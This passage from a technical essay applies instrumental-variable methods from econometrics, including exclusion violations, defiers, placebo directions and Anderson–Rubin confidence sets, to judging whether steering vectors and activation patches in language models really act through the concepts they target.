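They also criticise the experiments, arguing that a direction that reverses only 4.2 percent of answers looks like a failure to find anything. They add that a fall in logit difference can be large in percentage terms and trivial in practice. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference has halved. That is true, but in this experiment the average logit difference began at about 3.5, so a 46.7 percent fall is roughly 1.6, enough to cut the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed the low reversal rate, noting that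 several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without reversing the answer by itself.

The objection to the factual experiment seems stronger. The experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and a search that flexible may just learn to return one answer. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) added that the effect appeared strongest when the search overfitted a small dataset. Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

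The two sides agree about much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the name task, the residual-stream direction produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time and the MLP direction 4 percent, close to the original figures. They disagree about what counts as a true description of a network. One can describe the small network as copying x once, or as computing x − x + x, with two of the copies normally cancelling. Under the second description, the diagonal patch disturbs one of the cancelling copies and reveals real structure. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, but they find it implausible that every idle MLP in GPT-2 contains strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

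Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can produce the intended output without acting through the variable that normally controls it. According to Wu and colleagues, a large disconnected part in the patched direction v does not prove that this has happened. The dispute does not affect the claim that patching along v changes the answer, because the patch itself is the treatment. But a claim about what the model normally uses requires the patch to satisfy the exclusion restriction, and the patch's success is not evidence that it does.

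Steering is more prone to this problem than patching in one respect. Patching can change a dormant direction only by using variation along another direction, but steering can change it directly by adding a fixed amount. In the small network, adding 2 to the second hidden value changes the output from 1 to 5. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the edit. This advice is less useful for steering, because a vector added there can still push the activation to a value that ordinary inputs never produce.

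### Limits on the off-target effect

Economists have long known that exclusion rarely holds exactly. According to *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018), an early critic concluded that no valid instruments exist. Franklin Fisher replied that the bias changes continuously with the size of the violation, so a small enough violation causes little bias. Conley, Hansen and Rossi later developed this idea into a practical method. Instead of assuming that δ is zero, the researcher states a range for it and reports every β consistent with that range. Some statisticians call instruments with a limited violation "leaky".

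If δ lies between −d and d and π is positive, then

(ρ − d)/π ≤ β ≤ (ρ + d)/π

In the running example, ρ is 2 and π is 0.5. If off-target effects could change the logit difference by at most d = 0.5 in either direction, β lies between 3 and 5. With a π of 0.05 and a ρ of 0.2, the Wald ratio would still be 4, but with the same d, β could lie anywhere from −6 to 14. If she got the weaker first stage by shrinking the same vector, d might shrink too, and the range could stay the same. To include sampling error, she subtracts each possible δZ from Y, computes a confidence interval for β each time, and reports the range that covers all the intervals.

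Researchers who care only about whether the concept matters can check whether the range includes zero, which happens exactly when d is at least |ρ|. That condition doesn't involve π, provided the sign of π is known. So the "plural" researcher can conclude that β is positive if she is confident that off-target effects account for less than the whole change of 2. She needs a strong first stage only to say how large β is.

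These bounds assume that the concept has the same effect in every sentence. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) derives bounds on an average effect for two-valued instruments, allowing exclusion to fail for individual units. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) also relaxes exclusion by degrees. Its bounds can be much narrower than those that assume nothing about the instrument. It also notes that data can sometimes refute the assumptions, when no set of effects fits both the data and a perfectly valid instrument.

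The weak point of this method is the choice of d. Economists can base it on evidence such as family incomes. Researchers have no comparable evidence about the side effects of a steering vector, and anyone who wants a firm conclusion can always pick a small d. A paper should at least report the smallest d that would overturn its conclusion, so that readers can judge whether a side effect of that size is plausible.

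### Agreement between steering vectors

With one vector and one concept, ρ and π give only one estimate of β. Lal and colleagues explain that a researcher with more instruments than treatments can use an over-identification test. Valid instruments should all give the same β, apart from sampling error, so larger differences are evidence that at least one instrument is invalid.

Suppose that a second "plural" vector, built separately, has a π of 0.4 and a ρ of 0.8. Its ratio is 2, compared with 4 for the original. If each ratio has a standard error of 0.3 and their errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.42. The ratios are then about 4.7 standard errors apart, and the test rejects the hypothesis that they are equal. She would not know which vector was at fault, and both could be valid if the model responds nonlinearly or the two vectors change the concept in different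 sentences. She would probably test both on the same prompts, in which case the calculation must also allow for correlated errors.

The test is much less informative when the vectors agree. Two ratios agree whenever

δ₁/π₁ = δ₂/π₂

which holds if both violations are zero, but also if they are equally bad. This is likely for vectors built from similar data. Suppose the plural sentences in her dataset tend to be longer than the singular ones. Every difference of averages from that dataset then contains the same mixture:

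vector = number + length + noise

A researcher could split the prompts into ten parts and build a vector from each, but all ten vectors would push towards longer sentences as well as plural subjects. More data would reduce the noise and make the vectors agree more closely, but it wouldn't remove this shared error. Building vectors by different methods doesn't remove it either if every method uses the same sentences.

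The quarter-of-birth study shows how badly a passed over-identification test can mislead. The versions that Bound and colleagues re-examined had between 3 and 180 instruments, all based on quarter of birth, alone or combined with year or state of birth. The F statistics from their over-identification tests ranged from 0.725 to 0.932, which is unremarkable for valid instruments. But if a January birthday goes with lower family income, many of those instruments may share the same flaw. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* describes Small's more cautious way to use a passed test, which is to work out which violations could have gone undetected and how far they could change the estimate.

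Agreement in behaviour is even weaker evidence. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on five traits and found that vectors from different extraction methods, or with perpendicular changes added, could have equivalent effects on behaviour. It concludes that such effects alone do not justify saying that a vector represents a particular concept. An over-identification test at least compares ρ/π rather than ρ, but any flaw in the probe that measures π also affects the test.

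For the test to be useful, she should build vectors that are likely to err in different ways. One could come from regular plurals such as "boys", another from irregular ones such as "children", and a third from sentences matched for length. If their ratios agree, a shared off-target effect is less plausible but still possible. A few strong vectors are also better than many weak ones, as a placebo experiment on quarter of birth shows.

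### Placebo directions

Bound and colleagues replaced men's quarters of birth with random ones and repeated the original analysis 500 times. The fake instruments contained no information about schooling, yet the average estimated return to a year of schooling was 6.0 to 6.2 percent, close to the least-squares estimate. With about 180 fake instruments, the average standard error was only 1.5 percentage points. The final estimates did not reveal the problem, but the first-stage F statistics, which were close to 1, did. A researcher who combined 180 steering vectors that don't affect the targeted concept could get an equally plausible estimate.

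Interpretability researchers usually add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector and see whether the output changes. If the random vector barely changes the model's representation of the concept, its effect on the output must be mostly off-target, so that effect indicates how much adding a vector of that length disturbs the model.

The spread of effects over many random directions is a more useful summary than the average. For small pushes, v and −v have opposite effects, so the average is near zero even if individual directions have large effects. Kadu and colleagues measured how much more visible a predicted interaction between two components was when they patched both together rather than one at a time. In each run, they compared this ratio with the 95th percentile for 200 random directions. The ratio was above ten in 171 of 185 runs, but the typical 95th percentile for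 random directions was between 7.0 and 11.4 across their combinations of model and task. The ratio exceeded the random-direction percentile in 180 runs, which is therefore better evidence than its exceeding the threshold of ten.

However, random directions are bad at detecting the off-target effects that matter most for steering. In a high-dimensional space, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction. Makelov and colleagues estimate the typical overlap in GPT-2 small's residual stream at about 0.03, where 1 means the same direction. If the "plural" vector has an overlap of 0.5 with a direction for sentence length, a random vector of equal length pushes along that direction only about a fourteenth as hard. The random control could therefore show almost no effect even if the "plural" vector had a large off-target effect.

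The past-tense experiment of Shih and colleagues illustrates the danger. In Qwen, a random direction had only about a third of the steering vector's effect, so on that comparison alone the vector looks fairly specific. But one of the three structured directions that outperformed it was a vector built for another task. (The other two came from the difference between correct and shuffled examples of the past-tense task itself, so they are not true placebos.)

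The researcher testing the "plural" vector should therefore use structured placebos as well as random ones. She could build a vector from long and short sentences with singular subjects, rescale it to the norm of her "plural" vector, and measure its effect on both the probe and the verb. Shuffling the "plural" and "singular" labels before building a vector is less useful here, because it also breaks the association between number and sentence length that she is worried about.

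Placebo effects can also suggest a value for d. If 95 percent of random directions raise or lower the logit difference by less than 0.3, setting d to 0.3 gives a β between 3.4 and 4.6 in the running example. If the sentence-length vector changes the logit difference by 1.2, setting d to 1.2 gives a range of 1.6 to 6.4. The true direct effect could exceed either value of d, because the "plural" vector may have side effects that no placebo shares. For the same reason, she shouldn't simply subtract the placebo's effect from that of the "plural" vector.

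Shih and colleagues used another control to check for a direct push towards the answer. They kept the task the same but changed which output label stood for which answer. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them, and part of it stayed attached to the original label.

This control can be turned into a rough estimate of δ. Suppose the prompt asks for "A" if the subject is plural and "B" if it is singular, and then a second version swaps the letters. Let Y be the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" in both. If the concept works equally well under both instructions, and the push towards a letter does not depend on them, the two reduced forms are

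ρ₁ = βπ + δ

ρ₂ = −βπ + δ

δ is half the sum of the changes in Y under the two instructions. In an invented example, if steering changes Y by 2 under the first instruction and by −1 under the second, δ is 0.5 and the concept accounts for 1.5. This calculation would still miss an off-target effect that reverses with the labels. For example, the vector might make the model report the grammatical number of "keys" instead of "boy". The model would still follow the instructions perfectly, so δ would not include this effect.

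The same study's edits to a stored state passed a comparable test. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit the same but changed the next move, the predicted state also changed. The models gave the result of the actual move more often than the result of the alternative move, by 57 percentage points in one version of the task and 68 in the other. An edit that only pushed the models towards one fixed answer could not have produced this difference.

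## Prompts that do not respond or respond in reverse

The calculations so far mostly assume that the first stage and the effect are the same in every sentence. In practice, the "plural" vector may raise the probe's reading a lot in one sentence, leave it unchanged in another and lower it in a third. The subject's number may also matter more for the verb in some sentences than in others. The Wald ratio averages over these differences and can have the wrong sign even if the vector has no off-target effects.

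### Compliers and defiers

Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, worked out what the ratio estimates when effects differ from person to person. One of their examples is the Vietnam draft lottery, which set American men's priority for conscription. The lottery number is an instrument for the effect of military service on later earnings. Some men would have served, and others would have stayed out, whatever their number. The lottery didn't change whether these men served, so it can't be used to estimate how service affected their earnings. It is informative only about men who would have served with a low number but not with a high one.

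The same holds for steering. Suppose the probe gives a yes-or-no answer, so that D is either "singular" or "plural". There are then four kinds of sentence, which economists would name as follows:

| Type | Reading without steering | Reading with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | singular | plural |
| Never-taker | singular | singular |
| Always-taker | plural | plural |
| Defier | plural | singular |

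Never-takers and always-takers add nothing to the first stage and, if the exclusion restriction holds, nothing to the reduced form. That leaves

ρ = (share of compliers × their average effect) − (share of defiers × their average effect)

The effect among defiers is subtracted because steering removes the concept from them. The complier and defier terms can cancel, or the defier term can be larger, even if a plural subject favours "lock" in every sentence. Imbens and Angrist rule this out by assuming monotonicity, meaning that the instrument moves nobody in the opposite direction. The Wald ratio is then the average effect among compliers, which they call the local average treatment effect.

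Monotonicity is plausible for the draft, since a man who would serve at one draft priority is unlikely to stay out at a higher one. Imbens and Angrist also give an example where it probably fails, in which two officials screen applicants for a social programme and one admits more people than the other. If applicants are assigned to them at random, the official is otherwise a good instrument. But monotonicity requires the lenient official to accept everyone the strict one would have accepted, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria differently. Steering seems closer to this case, since a vector that raises a later layer's probe reading on average may still lower it in some sentences.

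### A negative ratio from positive effects

The probe's reading is usually a number, so sentences also differ in how far they move. Let πᵢ be the change in sentence i's reading and βᵢ the effect of the concept on its logit difference. Without off-target effects, steering changes that logit difference by πᵢβᵢ, and in a large sample

Wald ratio = (average of πᵢβᵢ) / (average of πᵢ)

Huntington-Klein (2020), in *Instruments with Heterogeneous Effects*, derives this formula and notes that researchers commonly misread it. The ratio is the unweighted average among compliers only if the instrument moves all of them by the same amount. Otherwise, a sentence that the instrument moves twice as far counts twice as much, and one that it moves backwards has a negative weight.

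Here is an invented example, with D as the probe's raw score:

| Share of sentences | πᵢ | βᵢ | Part of first stage | Part of reduced form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 3 | −0.12 | −0.36 |
| All | | | 0.04 | −0.20 |

The ratio is −0.20/0.04 = −5. The researcher would conclude that a plural subject strongly favours the singular verb, although the effect is positive in every sentence and averages 1.4.

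A first-stage test would not reveal this problem if she had enough sentences. The individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.32, so with 6,400 sentences, each run with and without steering, the concentration parameter is 6,400 × 0.04²/0.32² = 100. F would average about 101, well above the recommended minimum of 50.

Rewriting the formula helps to explain the error:

Wald ratio = average βᵢ + Cov(πᵢ, βᵢ)/(average πᵢ)

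In the example, the covariance is −0.256. Dividing it by 0.04 gives −6.4, and adding that to 1.4 gives −5. A small average first stage magnifies the covariance term just as it magnifies an off-target effect. If πᵢ and βᵢ were uncorrelated, the reversed sentences would weaken the instrument but not bias the ratio.

### How uneven steering is

Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to examine how the effect varied between prompts. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each dataset, they built a difference-of-means vector and added it to Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each prompt, they fitted a line to the logit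 difference as a function of strength. A negative slope meant that steering had the opposite of its intended effect on that prompt.

Every dataset had some prompts with negative slopes, and in several almost half did. Where steering worked poorly on average, the slopes often formed two clusters, sometimes one on each side of zero. Uneven steering seemed to depend more on the dataset than on the model, since the two models' average slopes had a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets.

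Part of the variation came from the letter that labelled the desired answer. In one dataset, for example, the model was easier to steer towards the desired answer when that answer was labelled "B". This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the data they used to build the vectors.

Such a bias could produce reversals without any defiers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering raises the desired answer's logit difference by 0.5 through the concept in every prompt, but also pushes the model towards "B" by 0.8. The total effect is 1.3 when the desired answer is "B" and −0.3 when it is "A". If each letter is the desired answer in half the prompts, then half the prompts respond in reverse even though the concept moved the right way in all of them, and the average effect is still 0.5.

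In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why steering is unreliable, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets. Steering moved about a third of the prompts in the wrong direction, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. A vector tended to be more reliable when the activation differences within its training pairs pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector itself, and when the positive and negative examples were far apart along that direction relative to their spread. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour well.

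Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and none was clearly the best. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions but tended to succeed on the same datasets. Their effects on individual prompts were much less consistent, and for some pairs of vectors the correlation across prompts was negative. A prompt that responds in reverse to one vector may therefore respond normally to another vector for the same trait. Whether a prompt is a "defier" depends on the vector, just as whether a person is a defier in economics depends on the instrument.

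Simpler measures may not predict whether steering succeeds. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found a correlation of only −0.045 between the separation of the positive and negative examples and the average trait score. Braun divided the separation by the spread and measured logit differences, whereas Bas and Novak used the unscaled difference and had another model grade free-text answers, so their result doesn't directly contradict Braun's. They also found that trait scores rose with steering strength at first and then fell, so comparing moderate steering with very strong steering could show a reversed effect that a comparison at lower strengths would not.

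Steering also varies a lot between models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks such as translation and naming capital cities. They used two kinds of vector that are meant to replace worked examples in the prompt. A function vector adds up the average outputs of selected attention heads, while a task vector replaces a whole activation at one layer. They applied each vector to a prompt without examples and compared the accuracy with that of the same model given five examples:

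| Share of that accuracy reached | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| at least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The entries are percentages of model–task combinations. These percentages are optimistic because Da Silva and colleagues took the best result over all layers and, in the middle column, also over many strengths and numbers of heads. Some models did not respond at any layer.

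### Whether the concept failed to move or failed to matter

With off-target effects included, steering changes the output for prompt i by

ρᵢ = πᵢβᵢ + δᵢ

If the output stays the same, the vector may have failed to move the concept, or the concept may have moved without affecting the output. If the output moves in the opposite direction to the one intended, πᵢ may be negative, βᵢ may be negative, or an off-target effect may outweigh both. Outputs alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, and Tan and colleagues, Bas and Novak, and Da Silva and colleagues measured only outputs after steering.

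Braun reported that the vector shifted negative examples onto positive ones along a classifier's direction, even in a dataset where steering worked poorly. But the classifier was applied to the same layer where the vector was added, so the shift doesn't show whether later layers keep the change.

Measurements from later layers can distinguish between the failures, as a study of speech recognition shows. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tested whether moving a recording's representation from a group with more transcription errors towards one with fewer would reduce the errors. They tracked both a probe's classification of the recordings and the word error rate.

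Steering Whisper raised the share of recordings that the next layer's probe assigned to the target group from 5.5 to 99.9 percent. At the last encoder layer, the share still rose from 5.1 to 96.5 percent. Yet the error rate fell by only 0.24 percentage points. As far as the probes can detect, steering changed the speaker attribute, but the change had little effect on the transcription.

Wav2Vec2 failed differently, because its later layers almost completely undid the effect of steering. Steering from male to female raised the next layer's share from 8.1 to 99.9 percent, but the last layer's share was 39.7 percent without steering and 40.6 percent with it. The error rate rose slightly, by 0.12 points. Probing only the next layer would have indicated a strong first stage.

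The Wald ratio, here Wav2Vec2's change in error divided by its change in probe reading, depends heavily on the choice of layer. It is about 0.13 points per full shift at the next layer and about 13 at the last. Bourrel and colleagues do not calculate this ratio. They chose the settings after an exploratory search, so their results show that both failures occur but not how often. The probe results are shares of whole groups, so they do not identify which recordings failed in which way.

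Shih and colleagues could also separate the two failures in their state-tracking task, because they knew which internal state the model should use. In one version of the task, they edited the state and then blocked a single attention connection from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next state. This left the edited state in place but kept the model from using it, removing 94 percent of the edit's effect, measured by how much more often the model followed the edited state than the original one. In the other version, blocking any single component removed at most 24 percent of the effect, so the model evidently used several routes.

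For ordinary steering, the evidence is less direct. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a steering vector had unequal effects on sycophantic and factual agreement. The model represented the two kinds of agreement differently, but none of the geometric properties the study measured explained the unequal effects. The paper suggests the cause probably lies in later processing, which it did not measure directly.

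*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts barely responded at standard steering strengths. At a strength of 8, nearly all of their logit differences moved, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. These prompts may be never-takers that stronger steering turns into compliers. It is equally possible that steering this strong changes the answer by some other route.

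### Watching individual reversals

Imbens and Angrist call monotonicity "fundamentally untestable" because nobody can observe what a man would have done with a different lottery number. A network can be run on the same prompt with and without the intervention, so researchers can see which prompts respond in reverse. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has the model always choose the most likely next token, so any difference between the two outputs comes from the steering. The researchers also run the model with steering at zero strength to check that their copy reproduces the original responses.

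The researcher with the "plural" vector can therefore list every sentence in which steering lowered the probe's reading. In the invented example, she would see changes of 0.2 in four-fifths of the sentences and −0.6 in the rest, so she would know not to trust the ratio of −5. A negative change could still be a probe error, so she should repeat the check with a second probe trained on different sentences.

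She can also compute a separate ratio for each sentence, but with off-target effects this equals βᵢ + δᵢ/πᵢ. Some off-target effects, like the push towards "B", cancel in the average but not in an individual sentence. The ratio is also almost useless when πᵢ is close to zero.

Without off-target effects, she could combine the sentences in several ways:

| Method | Weight on each sentence | Estimate |
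|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wald ratio | πᵢ | −5 |
| Drop the reversed sentences | πᵢ, if positive | 1 |
| Average the individual ratios | equal | 1.4 |
| Reverse the vector where it works backwards | size of πᵢ | 1.86 |
| Give each group its own first stage | πᵢ squared | 2.38 |

The last method, Huntington-Klein's, requires only that sentences within a group move in the same direction, but it gives even more weight to those that move furthest. All four positive estimates are valid averages of the same effects, so she has to say which average she wants.

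### Dropping prompts that do not respond

Leaving some prompts out can be reasonable. Huntington-Klein shows that people whom the instrument does not affect have no weight in the ratio, so removing them reduces noise without changing what the ratio estimates. Removing defiers makes the ratio estimate an average effect over compliers again. But these results assume the researcher knows each person's true first stage.

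Dropping defiers also restricts the estimate to the remaining sentences. In the example, that estimate is 1, while the average over all sentences is 1.4, because the vector worked backwards in the sentences where grammatical number mattered most. The estimate of 1 would therefore understate how much number affects the model's choice of verbs in general.

Prompts whose probe reading does not change are also worth keeping because they provide a test for off-target effects. If steering changes the output on such a prompt, either it acted through something other than the concept or the probe failed to detect a change in the concept. Angrist and Krueger ran a similar test on college graduates, checking whether quarter of birth affected the wages of men whose schooling it should not have changed.

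Selecting sentences by their response can create the appearance of a first stage where none exists. Suppose that a random vector changes the probe's reading on 200 sentences, and that the changes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a researcher keeps only the 100 or so sentences where the reading rose, the average change is about 0.8 and F is about 175, so the vector looks like a very strong instrument. If the output also happens to rise in those sentences for unrelated reasons, the ratio of the output change to the probe change will include that rise as if the concept had caused it.

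Selecting on the output is worse still, because any vector appears to work if she keeps only the prompts where it worked. The forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* discusses this temptation after describing two misleading averages. In the first, an internal feature seemed important for working out which of two people receives something, but the model used it only when the names came in one of the two possible orders. In the second, steering towards support for gun rights looked smooth on average but had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of prompts. The post recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean, and warns that trimming a dataset until the variance is small would eventually look like p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.

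A safer approach is to define groups by the text of the prompt before looking at any responses. For example, she could separate sentences with a plural noun near the subject from those without one. She could also find a rule that predicts reversals in half of the sentences and test it on the other half. A random vector should fail this test, because a rule that fits chance movements in one half will not predict them in the other. She should still report the result for all sentences and the size of each group.

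### Control variables

Researchers often add control variables, such as sentence length, to a two-stage least squares regression. Blandhol, Bonney and colleagues (2026) prove in *When is TSLS Actually LATE?* that this generally invalidates the local-average interpretation, even if there are no defiers. The interpretation holds only if the controls exactly reproduce the instrument's average value at every combination of the controls' values, a condition they call "rich covariates". Giving every combination its own indicator variable guarantees this. Of the 99 economics papers they surveyed that used instruments with controls, only one did so throughout.

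Their numerical example also applies to steering. Suppose the researcher steers 80 percent of short and long sentences but only 40 percent of medium ones, and controls for length with a straight line. The best-fitting line is flat at two-thirds, so it misses the pattern completely. With the shares of compliers and always-takers in their example, the regression estimates 9/7 of the compliers' effect minus 2/7 of the always-takers' effect. If those effects were 1 and 5, the estimate would be −1/7.

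The problem does not arise if steering is independent of the controls. She can ensure this by running every sentence both ways or by steering each one with the same probability. But independence does not protect her from reversals. Blandhol and colleagues cite work by Słoczyński showing that, even with rich covariates, the interpretation can fail if the instrument works in opposite directions at different values of a control. If the "plural" vector has the reverse effect only when a plural noun stands near the subject, her first stage must allow the vector's effect to differ between sentences with and without such a noun.

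## Confidence intervals that stay valid when the intervention is weak

Running every sentence with and without the "plural" vector avoids the problem with control variables, but the researcher still has only a sample of sentences, so she needs a confidence interval for the Wald ratio. The usual interval fails when the vector's effect on the concept may be close to zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering raises the logit difference Y by 0.30 on average, with a standard error of 0.06, and the probe's reading D by 0.10, with a standard error of 0.05. The errors in the two averages are uncorrelated. Call the averages ρ̂ and π̂ and their standard errors s_Y and s_D. The Wald ratio is 0.30/0.10 = 3, and the usual formula gives it a standard error of

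√(s_Y² + 3²s_D²)/π̂ = √(0.0036 + 0.0225)/0.10 ≈ 1.62

The usual 95 percent interval is the ratio plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.2 to 6.2.

This formula treats the ratio as a straight-line function of the two averages, which is a bad approximation when π̂ is near zero. The 95 percent interval for π alone runs from 0.002 to 0.198. Dividing 0.30 by those two values gives 150 and 1.5, so the usual interval for the ratio leaves out very large effects that are consistent with the data. The usual interval also includes zero, even though ρ̂ is five standard errors above zero. Andrews and colleagues note that statisticians have long known about this problem with ratios, and cite a 1954 paper by Fieller.

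The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, does not generally give valid confidence intervals when the intervention is weak. In the worst case, the vector has no effect on the concept (π = 0), but an estimate of π is practically never exactly zero, so the bootstrap simulates experiments in which the vector has some effect.

### The Anderson–Rubin test

Anderson and Rubin's 1949 test avoids the division. If β₀ is the true effect and the exclusion restriction holds, then ρ = β₀π, so ρ − β₀π is zero. The researcher estimates this difference by ρ̂ − β₀π̂, which has variance

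s_Y² − 2β₀s_YD + β₀²s_D²

where s_YD is the covariance between the errors in the two averages. She rejects β₀ at the 5 percent level if

(ρ̂ − β₀π̂)² > 1.96² × (s_Y² − 2β₀s_YD + β₀²s_D²)

The Anderson–Rubin confidence set contains every β₀ that the Anderson–Rubin test does not reject. In a reasonably large sample, ρ̂ − β₀π̂ is approximately normal whatever the value of π, so the test remains valid even if the vector has no effect on the concept.

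In a paired experiment, she can do this with an ordinary t test. For each sentence she takes the change in Y, subtracts β₀ times the change in D, and tests whether the average result is zero. Keeping every β₀ that passes gives what statisticians call Fieller's interval for a ratio of two means. Collecting the terms in β₀ gives a quadratic inequality:

(π̂² − 1.96²s_D²)β₀² − 2(ρ̂π̂ − 1.96²s_YD)β₀ + (ρ̂² − 1.96²s_Y²) ≤ 0

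With the invented numbers, this is

0.000396β₀² − 0.06β₀ + 0.0762 ≤ 0

which holds for β₀ between about 1.3 and 150. The next table keeps everything else the same and varies the standard error of D:

| Standard error of D | F | Usual 95% interval | Anderson–Rubin set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.7 to 4.3 | 1.8 to 4.5 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 1.3 to 4.7 | 1.7 to 5.4 |
| 0.03 | 11 | 0.9 to 5.1 | 1.5 to 7.6 |
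| 0.05 | 4 | −0.2 to 6.2 | 1.3 to 150 |
| 0.06 | 2.8 | −0.7 to 6.7 | below −16.8 or above 1.2 |

The two methods give nearly the same interval when F is 100. As the first stage weakens, the lower end of the Anderson–Rubin set hardly moves, but the upper end rises quickly.

When β₀ is zero, π̂ drops out and the Anderson–Rubin test is a t test of the reduced form. *Lecture 9* shows by simulation that it detects positive and negative effects of the same size equally well, while the usual test does not when the instrument is weak. The Anderson–Rubin test is therefore simpler and more reliable for a researcher who only wants to know whether the concept has an effect.

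### What an unbounded set means

The set is bounded only if the coefficient of β₀² is positive, which requires the first-stage F, π̂²/s_D², to exceed 1.96², or about 3.84. The set is therefore unbounded exactly when the researcher cannot reject, at the 5 percent level, the hypothesis that the vector has no effect on the concept.

The set in the last row of the table consists of two separate pieces. It includes negative values because the vector might slightly lower the probe's reading on average, in which case only a negative effect of the concept could explain the rise in Y. If π is positive, a negative β implies a negative ρ, which is very hard to reconcile with a ρ̂ five standard errors above zero. So if she has independent grounds for believing that π is positive, she can conclude that β is positive, though she can't give an upper limit. She shouldn't assume that π is positive merely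 because she named the vector "plural".

If ρ̂ is also close to zero, the set can be the whole number line. With uncorrelated errors, this happens when the squared t statistics for ρ̂ and π̂ add up to less than 3.84. For example, if each average is one standard error from zero, the squares add up to 2, and the set excludes no value of β. This set is certain to contain the true effect. The 95 percent is how often the method produces a set containing the true effect over many experiments, not the probability that this particular set does.

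Any valid method must sometimes produce an unbounded set. Andrews and colleagues explain why, using an argument that goes back to Gleser and Hwang and to Dufour. If π is zero, the data contain no information about β, so a valid 95 percent set must include each possible value, however large, at least 95 percent of the time. A set that is always bounded can't do this. The usual intervals are always bounded, so no adjustment that keeps their standard errors finite can make them valid for every π.

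With more than one treatment, data can be informative about one effect but not another. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* gives an example where the confidence set is bounded for one coefficient and unbounded for the other. A researcher who uses several vectors to separate the effect of grammatical number from that of sentence length could get a useful interval for number but not for length.

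### When the usual interval is good enough

Some economists think that these precautions are usually unnecessary with a single instrument. When that instrument is weak, the estimate is biased, but its standard error usually grows enough to compensate. Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, show that the usual 95 percent interval contains the true effect at least 90 percent of the time, however weak the instrument, unless endogeneity exceeds about 0.76 in absolute value. They define endogeneity as the correlation between the errors in ρ̂ − βπ̂ and in π̂, which in simple cases equals the correlation between U and V. It was never above 0.47 in the three well-known economic studies they re-examined, including the quarter-of-birth study.

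They also reply to Keane and Neal's objection that nearly all the usual test's false rejections are in one direction. They argue that an interval is conventionally judged by how often it contains the true value, regardless of which way it misses. That is reasonable for the interval as a whole, but it is little help to someone who mainly wants to know whether the effect is positive.

Their reassurance may not apply to steering. In the worked example, their formula gives an endogeneity of about −0.93 if the true effect is 3. The errors in ρ̂ and π̂ are uncorrelated, so most of the error in ρ̂ − 3π̂ is the error in π̂ multiplied by −3. This could happen if most of the variation in the probe's readings is noise unrelated to the model's output.

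Angrist and Kolesár derive a bound on endogeneity for the case where measurement error is the only problem. When the instrument is weak, the square of the endogeneity is at most about the share of the treatment's variation that is noise. For the endogeneity to exceed 0.76, noise would have to make up more than 58 percent of that variation. They estimate the share at about 10 percent for years of schooling. In a paired steering experiment, the relevant share is that of noise in the changes in the probe's reading, and there is no good reason to assume it is as low as for schooling.

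The main drawback of the Anderson–Rubin set is its length. Angrist and Kolesár calculate that it is 15 to 32 percent longer than the usual interval when F is 16, and 9 to 18 percent longer when F is 25. Andrews and colleagues compared the two in 34 published specifications with one instrument. Two of the Anderson–Rubin sets were unbounded, and the rest were 56.5 percent longer on average, but the difference was only 0.04 percent where the reported F was above 50. Andrews and colleagues recommend always reporting the Anderson–Rubin set when there is one instrument. This seems right for steering too, since the set is barely longer than the usual interval when the vector is strong.

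### Several vectors

With k vectors, the Anderson–Rubin test checks k equations at once, ρⱼ − β₀πⱼ = 0 for each vector j. The cut-off rises from 3.84 for one vector to 18.3 for ten. The test also checks whether the vectors agree on a single β, as an over-identification test does, and this uses some of its power. If they disagree strongly enough, the test rejects every β₀ and the confidence set is empty.

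An almost empty set is more dangerous than an empty one because it looks precise. *Weak instruments in multivariable Mendelian randomization* (2024), a paper on studies that use genes as instruments, attributes this warning to Davidson and MacKinnon. Suppose two strong vectors give ratios of 2 and 4, each with an independent standard error of 0.6 (invented numbers). The Anderson–Rubin set then runs from about 2.7 to 3.3. If the vectors had agreed perfectly on 3, it would have run from about 2.0 to 4.0, so the disagreement makes the result look more than three times as precise.

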